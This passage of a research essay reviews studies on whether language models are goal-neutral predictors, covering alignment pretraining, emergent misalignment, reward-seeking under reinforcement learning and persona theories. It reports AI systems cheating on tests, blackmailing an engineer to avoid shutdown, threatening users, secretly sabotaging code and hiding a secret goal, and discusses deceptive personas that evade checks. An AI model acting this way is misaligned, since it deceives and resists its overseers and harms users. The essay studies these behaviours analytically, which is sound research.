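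The forecasts of consequences also come from a text predictor, so they are only likely continuations and may repeat a common misconception. Bengio and colleagues propose to address this by relabelling the training data. They would record most sentences as claims made by a particular source, and only direct measurements, proofs and the like as facts. The predictor could then estimate whether a claim is true separately from whether someone would make it. They specify what the relabelling must achieve but don't yet have a complete algorithm for it.

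If this worked, it would give Armstrong something close to the oracle he assumed, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees don't prevent people from using the predictor inside an agent. They would add a guardrail that withholds an answer when the predicted harm from giving it is too high, so the system as a whole would deliberately serve some goals worse than others. The predictor itself would be "disinterested", their word for having no stake in what its predictions bring about. But a disinterested predictor is not necessarily goal-neutral. It may forecast the effects of common actions better than those of rare ones, and a wrapper whose goal calls for rare actions would then do worse with it.

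## How training gives a predictor dispositions, and how long they last

Besides uneven accuracy, language models acquire tendencies that look more like character, such as a readiness to accept or resist shutdown. Some come from the pre-training text and others from post-training. To find out where a tendency comes from, researchers change one part of the training and compare the resulting models.

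### What the training text makes likely

A base model has no default personality, as Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* explains, but its training text still determines how it continues a given opening. Suppose the text contains 1,000 passages in which someone orders an AI to shut down, and the AI resists in 600 of them. A well-trained predictor given the start of a similar passage will assign resistance a probability of about 0.6. If someone adds 1,000 passages in which the AI complies, the probability falls to about 0.3, though nobody has given the model a wish to survive or taken one away.

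Researchers call an AI's behaviour "aligned" if it fits what its developers and users intend, and "misaligned" otherwise. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) calls the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model draws on when a prompt casts it as a particular character its "alignment prior".

Such tendencies can appear in finished products. In February 2024, users of Microsoft's chatbot Copilot found that they could change how it behaved by complaining to it about its new name, SupremacyAGI, and about a law that required them to worship it. The chatbot adopted the name, called itself their master and threatened them with torture. Microsoft blocked the trick within days. The trick probably worked because supreme machines in stories are usually tyrants.

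Counting similar passages is only a rough guide, because models also apply what they have read in one form to situations of another form. A model trained on many news articles reporting that a company's assistant always answers in German may answer in German when a prompt gives it that assistant's name, even if it has never seen a conversation where the assistant did so. Researchers call this out-of-context learning. Because developers later tell the model that it is an AI, what people have written about how AIs behave can affect how the model itself behaves.

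### An experiment on text about AI

Tice and colleagues tested this by training language models from scratch and varying only the text about AI. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Each learned from about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), mostly from ordinary web text.

The first model was trained on the unfiltered text. For the second, the researchers used a blocklist to remove documents that discussed AI or portrayed menacing, intelligent non-human characters such as the computer HAL 9000. This removed about 9% of the main training text, which they replaced by repeating documents from the rest. The other two models were trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs face high-stakes decisions. The AI takes the misaligned action in one model's synthetic documents and the aligned action in the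 other's. Existing language models wrote these documents in many forms, including research papers, news reports and science fiction.

The researchers then asked each base model 4,174 questions, each describing a situation to an AI assistant and offering two actions. In one question, the assistant has to design its own successor. The aligned action is to give the successor the goals in the developers' specification, and the misaligned action is to make it loyal to the assistant's own values and hide this from evaluators. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503, to test whether any effect would carry over to them.

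The table gives how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Misalignment documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Alignment documents added | 9% | 6% |

The researchers presented the two options in both orders, so a model that guessed at random would have chosen the misaligned action half the time. The 9% rate is far below that, so the alignment documents clearly created a disposition. The model had not simply memorised the right answers, since it did even better on the held-out questions.

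The evidence that text about misaligned AI makes a model misbehave is weaker. Adding such text raised the rate of misbehavior by only 6 points on the matched questions and not at all on the held-out ones. Filtering out text about AI lowered the rate by 14 and 18 points, so the ordinary discussion of AI on the web probably does some harm, though in this experiment it only brought the model closer to choosing answers at random.

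Adding 5 billion tokens of alignment documents had a larger effect than using the blocklist to remove roughly 46 billion tokens from the main training text, so the amount of text does not explain these results. The added documents often describe an AI that considers the misaligned action and rejects it, with reasons. The filtered model's training text contained hardly any examples of an AI facing such a decision.

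Timing also made a difference. The researchers trained another model on alignment documents only in a short extra stage at the end of base training, using about a tenth as many tokens of them as for the model trained on such documents throughout. After post-training, it chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on them throughout.

Tice and colleagues gave every model the same post-training, first on 2.15 million example conversations and then on 270,000 pairs of answers, from which the model learned to prefer one answer to the other. They then repeated the matched questions with a prompt that asked the assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless. The models still differed. The model trained with alignment documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model.

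The model trained on the misalignment documents started out more misaligned than the unfiltered model but ended up less misaligned, both with and without the special prompt. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. When they added misalignment documents late in base training instead, some models stayed worse after post-training. A disposition in a base model therefore doesn't reliably predict even the direction in which the finished assistant will differ from others.

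Training on the alignment documents lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by at most 4 percentage points, from 49% to 45%. Each model was trained only once, so part of the difference could be chance. The researchers also used no reinforcement learning, which now makes up a large part of post-training at the leading companies.

### What fine-tuning teaches beyond its examples

Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning can create dispositions that appear in none of the examples. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises an experiment in which Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned assistants to answer programming requests with code that contained security flaws. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming, and the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and an open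 model from the Qwen family. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that the fine-tuned models advised a bored user to try expired medicines, suggested theft and violence as ways to make money, and gave Hitler as their favourite historical figure. Betley and colleagues named this "emergent misalignment".

In another version of the experiment, the user asks for insecure code, for instance for a cybersecurity class. The answers in the training data still contained security flaws, but these models did not become misaligned in general, so the flaws alone cannot be the cause. The two versions differ in what an answer implies about whoever gives it. An assistant that secretly puts a security hole in a beginner's program is sabotaging it, while one that gives the same code to a student who asked for it is only doing as requested. One explanation, developed in the persona selection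 model, is that fine-tuning makes the model more likely to play the kind of character who would give the answers in the training data.

Developers have turned this into a precaution called inoculation prompting. If the training examples contain bad behaviour, they add an instruction that asks for it, so that the model learns to behave that way when asked rather than in general. Tice and colleagues count it among the best defences against emergent misalignment, which their own alignment documents did not prevent.

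The effects of fine-tuning can spread in this way even when nothing in the examples is harmful. According to Astral Codex Ten, some of the same researchers trained a model in a follow-up to give the nineteenth-century names of birds. The model then answered other questions as a person of that century might, and its answers included the claim that a woman's proper place was in the home.

Other dispositions appear only in settings like the one where the model learned them. In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude, the company's AI model, on the worst tasks they could find, including many that rewarded cheating. This model, named Hacker Opus, cheated readily on tests. But it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet, just as the ordinary model did. It did these things only when the researchers told it that it would be graded and placed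 a visible grader in its environment.

Astral Codex Ten suggests that the model may treat cheating as an accepted part of such tasks, much as the students' requests made insecure code acceptable. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist instead proposes that reflexes, such as an irritating writing style, carry over from training to ordinary use, while elaborate plans to beat a test do not, because they only make sense in a test. This proposal is based on everyday experience with two models, not an experiment, but it fits the results for Hacker Opus. Neither idea explains why emergent misalignment spreads as far as it does.

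### What reinforcement learning selects

In reinforcement learning, a model's score depends on the result, so training rewards different habits equally if they lead to the same result. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, gives the example of a machine that earns reward for picking up rubbish. Training strengthens whatever internal patterns led to the action. These might include a reflex triggered by nearby rubbish, or a motivation to earn reward, which favours any action that the machine predicts will be rewarded.

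Training can also spread traits that contribute nothing to the score. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses this with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the change in how common a trait is over one step of training is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z),

where z is 1 for a response that has the trait and 0 for one that lacks it, and w is the factor by which training multiplies that response's probability. The trait becomes more common if responses that have it also tend to gain probability, whatever the reason.

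Suppose half of a model's answers have a confident tone, and 60% of the confident answers are correct, compared with 40% of the others. A training step that ignores tone multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 1.25 and of every wrong answer by 0.75. The probability of a confident answer is therefore multiplied by 0.6 × 1.25 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 1.05, so the share of confident answers rises from 50% to 52.5%. In a simulation with a very simple model, a trait with no effect on reward became more or less common according to its correlation with the quality that earned reward, much as the equation predicts.

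If no response has the trait, the covariance is zero and training cannot spread the trait. Reinforcement learning therefore acts on traits that earlier training has supplied, and how common each one is at the start affects the result. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, from the group that ran the experiment on text about AI, describes "rich-get-richer dynamics".

An inherited disposition can determine which of several successful strategies the finished model adopts. In a standard form of reinforcement learning, the average push that a strategy receives is its probability multiplied by its reward minus the average reward. Suppose a model uses strategy A 9% of the time and strategy B 1% of the time, both always earn a reward of 1, and everything else it tries earns 0. The average reward is 0.10, so the push on A is 0.09 × 0.90 = 0.081 and the push on B is 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009.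 Although both strategies work equally well, training strengthens A nine times as fast because the model already used it more often.

A strategy that earns reward in many tasks can overcome a poor start. Working out what the grader wants and supplying it earns reward in almost every task, whereas checking a program against its visible tests helps only in tasks that have them. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) sets out a formal framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common in training. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

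*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a simplified mathematical model. Enough variety in the training tasks can make reward-seeking dominant by the end of training, however rare it is at the start. For each tenfold drop in its starting probability, developers must multiply the variety by a roughly constant factor. Real training may or may not be varied enough for this to happen.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for reward-seeking in real models. It is hard to detect because, when the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that aims to please the grader behaves the same as one that aims to do what the developers want. To separate the two aims, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents in which the grader and the developers favor different things. One copy's documents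 said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's said the reverse. Both copies were then given a programming task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. If the model follows the grader, the first copy should break the promise more often than the second.

The models came from different points in a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. Early in the run, the copy that had read that the grader rewards finishing broke its promise 40% of the time, compared with 24% for the other copy. Late in the run the rates were 87% and 9%, so the gap had grown from 16 points to 78. The late model had already broken its promise at a rate close to 87% before reading any of the documents. In tests of programming style, where the invented preferences concerned details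 such as quotation marks, the models also sided with the grader more often as training went on. When the documents gave conflicting preferences to two other authorities, such as users and developers, the models' behaviour changed comparatively little over the run.

The same team measured OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b before and after training that rewarded cheating on tests. The average shift in behaviour towards the grader's supposed preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

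This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to what it expects a grader to reward, but it may not always do so. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the test and did not find the effect. The project used Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. OpenAI's run and Olmo's may have differed in length, in the variety of tasks or in what the model was like beforehand, all of which matter according to the theories above.

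### How much survives later training

A predictor's history matters more if later training cannot easily erase its earlier dispositions, and Ji and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that erasing them is hard. They describe language models as elastic, meaning that a model resists training that moves it away from what it learned in pre-training and readily returns toward it when the direction of training is reversed.

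"Language Models Resist Alignment" tested for resistance by comparing training in two directions, using versions of a model from successive stages of alignment training. An earlier version was trained on the later stage's data, and a later version on the earlier stage's data. Going backwards produced a lower training error in every model and dataset tested. The paper also reported a rebound, in which an aligned model fine-tuned on examples of the opposite behaviour returned quickly towards what it had learned in pre-training. Models that had received more alignment training behaved better at first but deteriorated faster.

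They attribute this to the quantity of data. A model learns to compress all the text it has seen, and there is far more pre-training text than alignment data, so pre-training influences the model much more. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, for instance, the base models learned from about 550 billion tokens, while the example conversations in post-training contained about 4 billion.

Quantity cannot be the whole explanation, though. Tice and colleagues got most of their effect from half a billion tokens of alignment documents at the end of base training, less than a thousandth of the total. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) adds that the examples that cause the most reversion are those whose answers are furthest from what the aligned model would have predicted.

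If the base model leans towards aligned actions, elasticity, the tendency to return to pre-training behaviour, should help to preserve them. Tice and colleagues found that the effects of their documents also survived further training on harmless material.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied a disposition that had survived full post-training. In 2025, Anthropic had reported that models across the industry sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid shutdown. *How Anthropic aligns its models*, a news summary of the research, attributes this behaviour to the pre-trained model rather than to faulty rewards. The usual safety training consisted of chat without tool use, so it left the tendency in place when models acted through tools.

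Kutasov and colleagues tried several remedies on older Claude models. Training on cases like those in the test improved the score on that test but made no difference in separate audits. Training the model to advise people about their ethical dilemmas, a quite different task, reduced its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training on stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, also helped. These last two remedies resemble Tice and colleagues' alignment documents, and their success suggests that the same mechanism works in much larger models.

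The successful cases may not be typical. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026), written on behalf of the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, says that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is the team's general judgement, not the result of one experiment, but the team has unusually good access to the models concerned.

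OpenAI has had more encouraging results. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues added a small share of realistic conversations to the usual reinforcement learning and rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, the model improved on 44 of 53 tests. Training on health conversations alone improved results on tests of cheating and deception. Later fine-tuning on harmful examples also did less damage to these traits. Improvement on many different tests is better evidence of a broad change than success on one, though Kutasov and colleagues' audits show that a model can do well on tests without changing much elsewhere.

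Two dispositions in the same model can also differ greatly in how long they last. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes a small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, that researchers had trained to have certain preferences, including one about cheese and one for American options, such as American companies. They then gave it further reinforcement learning. In a set of runs where nothing in the reward opposed either preference, the cheese preference always held at 90% or more, while the preference for American options ended anywhere between 19% and 89%.

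After ordinary training on programming tasks, a version that had learned only its rules still chose the American option 59.5% of the time, while a version that had also learned the values behind its rules did so 77% of the time. This agrees with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that reasons help, although it is a single comparison. It is unclear why the cheese preferences lasted longer than the patriotic ones. Political preferences may overlap with more of what the model does in other tasks, so that training on those tasks disturbs them more often.

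### From behaviour to forecasts

These experiments measure what models do or choose, which is poor evidence of whether they can forecast the consequences of actions accurately, as Armstrong's oracle must. An assistant that refuses to plan a burglary may still be able to predict accurately how likely the burglary is to succeed. A model can choose the aligned action in one of Tice and colleagues' questions without estimating what the misaligned action would achieve. None of these studies compares a model's forecasts with real events to see whether the errors favour some goals over others.

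A few of the results come close to answering this question. Tice and colleagues say their test measures how a model predicts that an AI assistant will behave. On the matched questions, two models that differed in about 1% of their training text chose the misaligned action 51% and 9% of the time. If a wrapper asked both models how a rival company's AI would behave in the same situations, and they answered in the same proportions, at least one would be badly wrong. However, the researchers did not ask about other AIs, and a model that predicts its own behaviour partly makes the prediction true by acting on it.

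Højmark and colleagues trained models on false documents about what a grader would reward. This changed what the models expected to follow from an action, since a grader's response is one of the action's consequences, and the late o3 model acted on the false information. Training text can therefore distort a model's expectations in a way that affects its choices. But the researchers planted this error deliberately and inferred the models' false expectations from their behaviour, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary text produces such errors or which goals they would hinder.

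PIQA, one of the tests of general ability in Tice and colleagues' study, is partly about consequences, since it asks which of two methods would achieve an everyday physical goal. The unfiltered model got 66% right, and the model that had read alignment documents throughout training got 55%, where guessing would give 50%. The models that received the documents later in training scored 58% and 63%. Tice and colleagues think the losses may come from disturbing a mixture of text tuned for such tests, or from changing the order of the data. A lower score across all questions means a worse predictor whatever the goal. It would count against goal-neutrality only if the errors were more common for the actions that some goals require.

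A direct test would use events that happened after the model's training text ended, so that the model could not recall the results. Suppose researchers collected 200 hostile takeover bids and 200 negotiated mergers, with half of each group successful, and asked the model for each one's chance of success. If the forecasts averaged 0.50 for the mergers and 0.35 for the takeovers, the model would be underrating the ruthless option. Running the same test on the base model and the finished assistant would indicate whether the bias came from the training text or post-training.

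## Whether the dispositions belong to the predictor or to the characters it predicts

Suppose a wrapper prompts a language model to predict what an AI in charge of a power station would do if its owners tried to replace it, and the model predicts that the AI would probably lock them out. This may be an accurate prediction about AI characters as people write them. If so, the tendency to seize control belongs to the character, and the wrapper can get a different prediction by describing someone else, such as an elderly night watchman. But the model may instead make every character it predicts more aggressive. In that case the tendency belongs to the predictor, and changing the description won't remove it.

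A tendency counts against goal-neutrality only if it belongs to the predictor rather than to the characters it predicts. If 60% of AI characters and 10% of night watchmen would seize control, a predictor that gives those figures is correct about both. One that gives 75% and 25% overestimates both, and the error may lead a wrapper to reject a good plan that depends on the watchman staying peaceful.

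### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues think most of an AI assistant's dispositions belong to a character. In their persona selection model, a language model learns to simulate many personas during pre-training, and post-training then refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. They think people who use an AI assistant are mainly dealing with that character. The language model is roughly like an author, and the Assistant is like a character in the author's novel.

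They describe post-training as updating on evidence. A base model in effect gives some weight to each of many hypotheses about the Assistant, for instance that it is helpful, that it is rude, or that it is manipulative. Each training example shifts weight toward the hypotheses under which the Assistant would have given the example's reply, and away from the others.

This explains emergent misalignment, in which Betley and colleagues' models turned malicious after training on insecure code. Suppose a model starts with 98% of its weight on a conscientious Assistant and 2% on a malicious one. It is then trained on an example in which the Assistant slips a security flaw into a beginner's program. If a conscientious Assistant would do that one time in 1,000 and a malicious one would do it one time in five, the weight on the malicious Assistant rises to 0.02 × 0.2 / (0.02 × 0.2 + 0.98 × 0.001),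 or about 80%. If the user had asked for the flaw, either Assistant would probably have supplied it, and the weight on the malicious one would have stayed near 2%.

The explanation depends on likelihoods that nobody has measured. Careless programmers who mean no harm write plenty of insecure code. If the model had also given 10% of its weight to a careless Assistant that writes insecure code one time in five, carelessness would end up with about 80% of the weight and malice with only 16%. The persona selection model could therefore also have explained a result in which fine-tuning made the models only careless. A defender can reply that the flaws in the training examples look deliberate, since the code often had no need for the insecure feature. Even so, explaining the result afterwards is a weaker test of the theory than predicting it would have been.

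### Evidence that the Assistant is a character

Other results on generalisation are harder to explain without characters. Marks and colleagues cite a model that researchers trained to talk like the benevolent Terminator of the second film. When told that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it behaved like the killer in that film. The model had evidently filled in the rest of the character from its earlier training.

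*Story Imprinting* (2026) tests more directly where a trait ends up. The researchers trained models on stories containing pairs of characters with opposing behaviours, and the assistant adopted the behaviour of the character it more closely resembled. The same held for other personas that the researchers prompted, including personas in base models. If training had simply changed the predictor, the trait should have spread to every persona alike.

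Assistants also behave in ways that nobody would have rewarded in post-training but that suit a character modelled on people. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology". A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie.

Some of these borrowed traits come from fiction about AI. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other assistants, and began its private reasoning for it with an unfinished sentence about taking care not to reveal its secret goal. The model completed the sentence with "making paperclips", planned how to hide this goal, and then gave the user a harmless answer. The researchers find it extremely implausible that any part of post-training had encouraged a goal of making paperclips, which is the stock example in stories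 of AI takeover. The opening words implied that the Assistant had a secret goal, and the model supplied a likely one. The completion is therefore good evidence of what the model expects of AI characters with secrets, but it does little to show that Claude has a secret goal.

Studies of models' internal activity also support the theory. In the misaligned versions of GPT-4o, one internal feature controlled the bad behaviour more than any other, and researchers could increase or reduce the behaviour by adjusting that feature. The same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Another group found a direction in models' internal activity that separates the Assistant from other personas. This direction already exists in base models, where it is associated with helpful, professional kinds of people. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) similarly reports that researchers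 could detect emotion in the internal activity of base models as accurately as in that of post-trained ones.

This evidence may be lopsided because, as Marks and colleagues point out, features carried over from pre-training may be easier to interpret than features that post-training creates. Some features exist only in post-trained models, such as ones connected with refusing requests, though in one study they made up less than 1% of the total.

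### What else a model might contain

Even if the Assistant is a character, the model could still contain something with aims of its own. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) made the more general point that a model's success at prediction does not show what it is doing internally. The model might be a loose collection of rules of thumb, a simulator that can play many different people, or a predictive model of the world. It might also be an agent that wants power and predicts well only so that training does not change it.

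The study compares the candidates by what each one tracks. A plain predictor tracks what its data would contain, for example whatever appeared on certain websites between 2015 and 2022, and outputs the most likely continuation. A disguised paperclip maximiser tracks the number of paperclips in the world and outputs whatever will lead to more of them. During training, good predictions serve that purpose, so the two give the same outputs. Their outputs may differ in situations unlike those in training.

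Marks and colleagues describe a range of views about what surrounds the Assistant in a finished model. On the **operating system** view, the model is a neutral simulation engine, with no more purpose than the laws of physics, and the Assistant is a person inside the simulation. In a strict version of this view, post-training only changes which simulation runs. A looser version allows small additions, such as a filter that removes sexual content from the simulation's output.

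On the **router** view, post-training adds a simple mechanism that picks which persona to use. Suppose developers reward a model for keeping users engaged. It might learn to switch personas when it predicts that the user is likely to get bored. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement, even though none of the personas cares about it.

A router that switches between personas can also deceive, even if none of the personas is deceitful. Marks and colleagues imagine a model with two personas, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a lying Alice, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob's denial would be sincere, so checking the persona for signs of lying would not reveal the deception.

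The **shoggoth** view holds that the model has goals of its own, possibly alien ones, and plays the Assistant only because doing so serves those goals. In an unusual enough situation, according to this view, it could stop playing the Assistant. The name comes from a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction, which a popular cartoon shows wearing a friendly mask.

There are also intermediate cases. Behind the Assistant there may be an **actor**, a second human-like persona playing the part. A faithful actor makes no difference to the performance, but an unfaithful one distorts it, as a human actor would by changing Hamlet's lines to call for higher pay for actors. Or the model may be simulating a **narrative** with a direction of its own, such as the story of a helpful assistant who is slowly corrupted. The Assistant in such a story doesn't plan its corruption, and perhaps no other character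 does either.

These views have different consequences for someone who wants to use the model as the predictor in Armstrong's construction.

| View | Is the predictor goal-neutral? | Could a wrapper work around the disposition? |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Yes, if it is also equally accurate about what each goal requires | Yes, by describing another character, though a filter would remain |
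| Router | Not for goals that conflict with the rule for choosing personas | Often, by specifying the persona and checking for switches |
| Unfaithful actor | Not for goals that the actor opposes | Perhaps, with a prompt that leaves the actor no part to play |
| Narrative | Not for goals that the expected plot would frustrate | Often, by asking for forecasts in a form that has no plot, such as a table of statistics |
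| Shoggoth | No | Not reliably, because the model could falsify any forecast when that served its own goal |

The condition in the first row matters because an engine without goals, like Bengio and colleagues' disinterested predictor, can still serve some goals badly. Marks and colleagues give the example of a character in a story who says that water boils at 50°C. The story's author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known the right temperature. An author who doesn't know it will give the same mistake to every character who boils water, whether they are making tea or poison. Such errors come from the predictor, even if only the characters have agency.

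### Reasons to expect a neutral engine

Marks and colleagues do not know which view is right, but they give two reasons why an assistant's agency might come entirely from its personas. One is that post-training may teach the model little that is new. For example, a base model can write good code but often writes bad code because bad code is common in its data, and post-training may mostly make it write the good kind more often. The evidence on this is mixed. In one study, models struggled to learn ciphers that were rare in their pre-training text. In another, small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seemed to learn to solve them from scratch.

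The other reason is that using a persona is a convenient way for a model to do well in post-training. Developers mostly reward a model for conversing as a helpful, knowledgeable person would, and a base model can already simulate such a person. Adapting an existing persona is simpler than building a new kind of agent. Marks and colleagues compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers.

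*Conditioning Predictive Models* makes a separate argument about base models, based on simplicity. Once a model has the knowledge of the world that any good predictor needs, the goal of predicting the next piece of text takes very little extra information to specify, so a disguised agent with some other goal would not be much simpler than an honest predictor. The paper acknowledges that a predictor must also represent how its data were collected, which may be complicated and so weakens the argument. The argument is weaker still after post-training, because a goal such as satisfying human preferences takes far more information to specify than prediction does.

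Heavier reinforcement learning could undermine the case for neutrality. Networks that started from random settings have learned superhuman chess and Go by reinforcement learning alone, with no human games to imitate, so agency can arise without personas. A model has more opportunity to develop such agency when reinforcement learning makes up more of its training. Marks and colleagues think this is most likely in tasks where a human-like character would be of little use, such as interpreting genomic data or directly running hundreds of scattered factories. However, each generation of models learns from text about earlier AI systems, so personas have a growing number of AI characters to draw on.

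They noticed no decline in the theory's usefulness during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they did not measure it. Højmark and colleagues found that o3 became more responsive to its grader during reinforcement learning. This does not decide the matter, because either an Assistant eager to please examiners or a mechanism outside any persona would behave that way.

### Signs that the predictor itself is biased

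One experiment by Marks and colleagues comes close to testing a forecast. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user offers two tasks and flips a coin to choose between them. Heads meant a probability puzzle, which Claude likes, and tails meant working out how to poison a city's water supply, which it strongly dislikes. The text broke off just before the result, while the user was still speaking. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions with different tasks, and with the sides of the coin swapped, it systematically favoured the outcome Claude would prefer. The base model usually gave each side about 50%.

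Claude's preferences between tasks don't affect how a coin lands, so a wrapper that relied on these probabilities would be biased toward those preferences. The strict operating system view therefore fails for this model. The looser version still holds if the Assistant's traits have spread to the model's other predictions. The result is also consistent with the model having preferences of its own, or having learned to expect stories in which things go the Assistant's way. The base model showed no such bias, so post-training must have caused it.

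Other studies have looked for a common bias across many characters. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) stopped 40 stories partway through and had six commercial models act out the rest, each playing all the main characters. At 3,846 decisions, they also removed the character's personality, leaving only the name, location and memories, to see what the model would do by default. A judge model used a five-step scale to rate how forcefully each character acted, from yielding to crossing a line by means such as violence, theft or deceit.

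In about three-quarters of decisions, the personality already allowed the default action. When it did not, the default was more often too mild than too forceful. When the personality called for crossing a line, the characters did so 80% of the time and did something milder the other 20%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model sets a cautious limit on how far any character will go. Only 7 of the 240 replays ended with a goal achieved, whereas 39 of the 40 original stories resolved their central conflict.

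The study's figures also fit a tendency to choose options nearer the middle of the scale. When the personality called for yielding, the mildest option, the characters did something more forceful 33% of the time, so they departed from gentle roles more often than from ruthless ones. The set-up may also have contributed to the stalemates, because the same other models ran the story world and decided when to stop in every replay. The study does show that these models play some characters less faithfully than others. An agent that carries out four in five ruthless steps would hinder a wrapper with a ruthless goal, but the wrapper could still succeed.

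The bias may arise because the model keeps some of the Assistant's dispositions when it plays a role. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh et al., 2026) compared the internal features of a small Google model, Gemma-3-4B-IT, when it answered normally, when it played a part such as a janitor or a dog, and when it wrote a story. The roles kept a core of features associated with the Assistant, which characters in stories lacked. If larger models are similar, a wrapper that has to predict what a ruthless negotiator would do should prompt for a story about one instead of telling the assistant to be one. However, the finding is based on a handful of features, and Claude's coin flips show that the Assistant's preferences can also affect text that is not in its voice.

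*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) reports another trace of the Assistant in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The model played characters such as a pirate or a dragon and judged whether it had written a given summary. For the most distinctive characters, the best predictor of its answer was usually how much easier the text was to predict for the character than for the Assistant. Nearly all the other personas worked less well than the Assistant as the baseline. The evidence is correlational, but it suggests that a post-trained model does not treat all its personas equally.

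Some traits of the underlying model have no obvious connection with goals. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, ran simulated social networks in which five models played the users. They could identify the model from the wording of the posts 92% of the time, and the persona 33% of the time. The comparison favors the model, since there were only five models to choose from and far more personas. But the same persona received 23% fewer comments per post when Magistral-Small played it than when gpt-oss-20b did. A wrapper whose goal is attention would do better with gpt-oss-20b, whatever character it uses.

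Biases in forecasts bear most directly on Armstrong's argument. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) asked 16 models for the probability that a venture would succeed and, separately, that it would fail. The score is the sum of the two answers minus 100, averaged over 60 situations. Fourteen models scored above zero, by up to 16.6 points, and two Claude models scored below zero. In the two models checked for this, it made almost no difference whether the question was about a stranger, the user or the user's friend, so the error does not seem to depend on who the forecast is about.

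A positive score means that the model overrates whichever outcome the question names. Cho and Koshiyama call this optimism, but the score cannot show that a model is optimistic. A model that gave success 70% and failure 30% when the true chances were even would be optimistic and would score zero. A wrapper can correct the overrating by asking both questions and rescaling the answers to total 100%, so that 66% and 44% become 60% and 40%. This would not remove consistent optimism, which only a comparison with real outcomes would reveal.

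The study is more informative about the source of the inconsistency. Post-training moved Llama-3.2-3B from −6.4 to +18.7, and Qwen3-14B from +16.1 to almost exactly zero, so it can make a predictor worse or better, depending on the method. When the question stated the relevant rate, the inconsistency disappeared in every model.

### Which observations would tell the views apart

Researchers could keep a forecasting question fixed and change the text around it. Suppose a test like the one with takeovers and mergers found that a model underrates hostile bids. If it does so only when it speaks as the Assistant, and gives accurate figures when it continues a banker's memoir or a table of past bids, the error belongs to the character. If the error appears in all three contexts, it belongs to the predictor. A router would instead produce abrupt changes in knowledge or manner at moments when the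 change helps to bring about some result. If a narrative were responsible, the error should grow when the text reads like the build-up to a downfall and shrink when the same facts appear in a plain list.

It is harder to distinguish a predictor with a fixed bias from one with a goal. The best evidence of a goal would be an error that reverses when the opposite error becomes more useful to that goal. For example, two companies might consult the same model about the risk of giving an AI system more access to their computers. One grants access if the forecast risk is low, while the other grants it if the forecast risk is high, because it wants the AI to deal with the threat. A model with a fixed bias towards low figures would give low figures to both, whereas a model with the goal of gaining access would give a low figure to the first company and a high one to the second, whatever character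 it was playing. Accurate figures for both would be weaker evidence that the model had no such goal, since a model with that goal might recognise the test.

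## The argument that inherited dispositions refute the existence claim

Suppose researchers ran such tests and found that every capable language model forecasts better for wrappers with ordinary human goals than for wrappers with strange ones. On the practical reading, this would be a fact about language models, while on the in-principle reading it would result from a more general fact, that no system can become highly intelligent without acquiring values of certain kinds.

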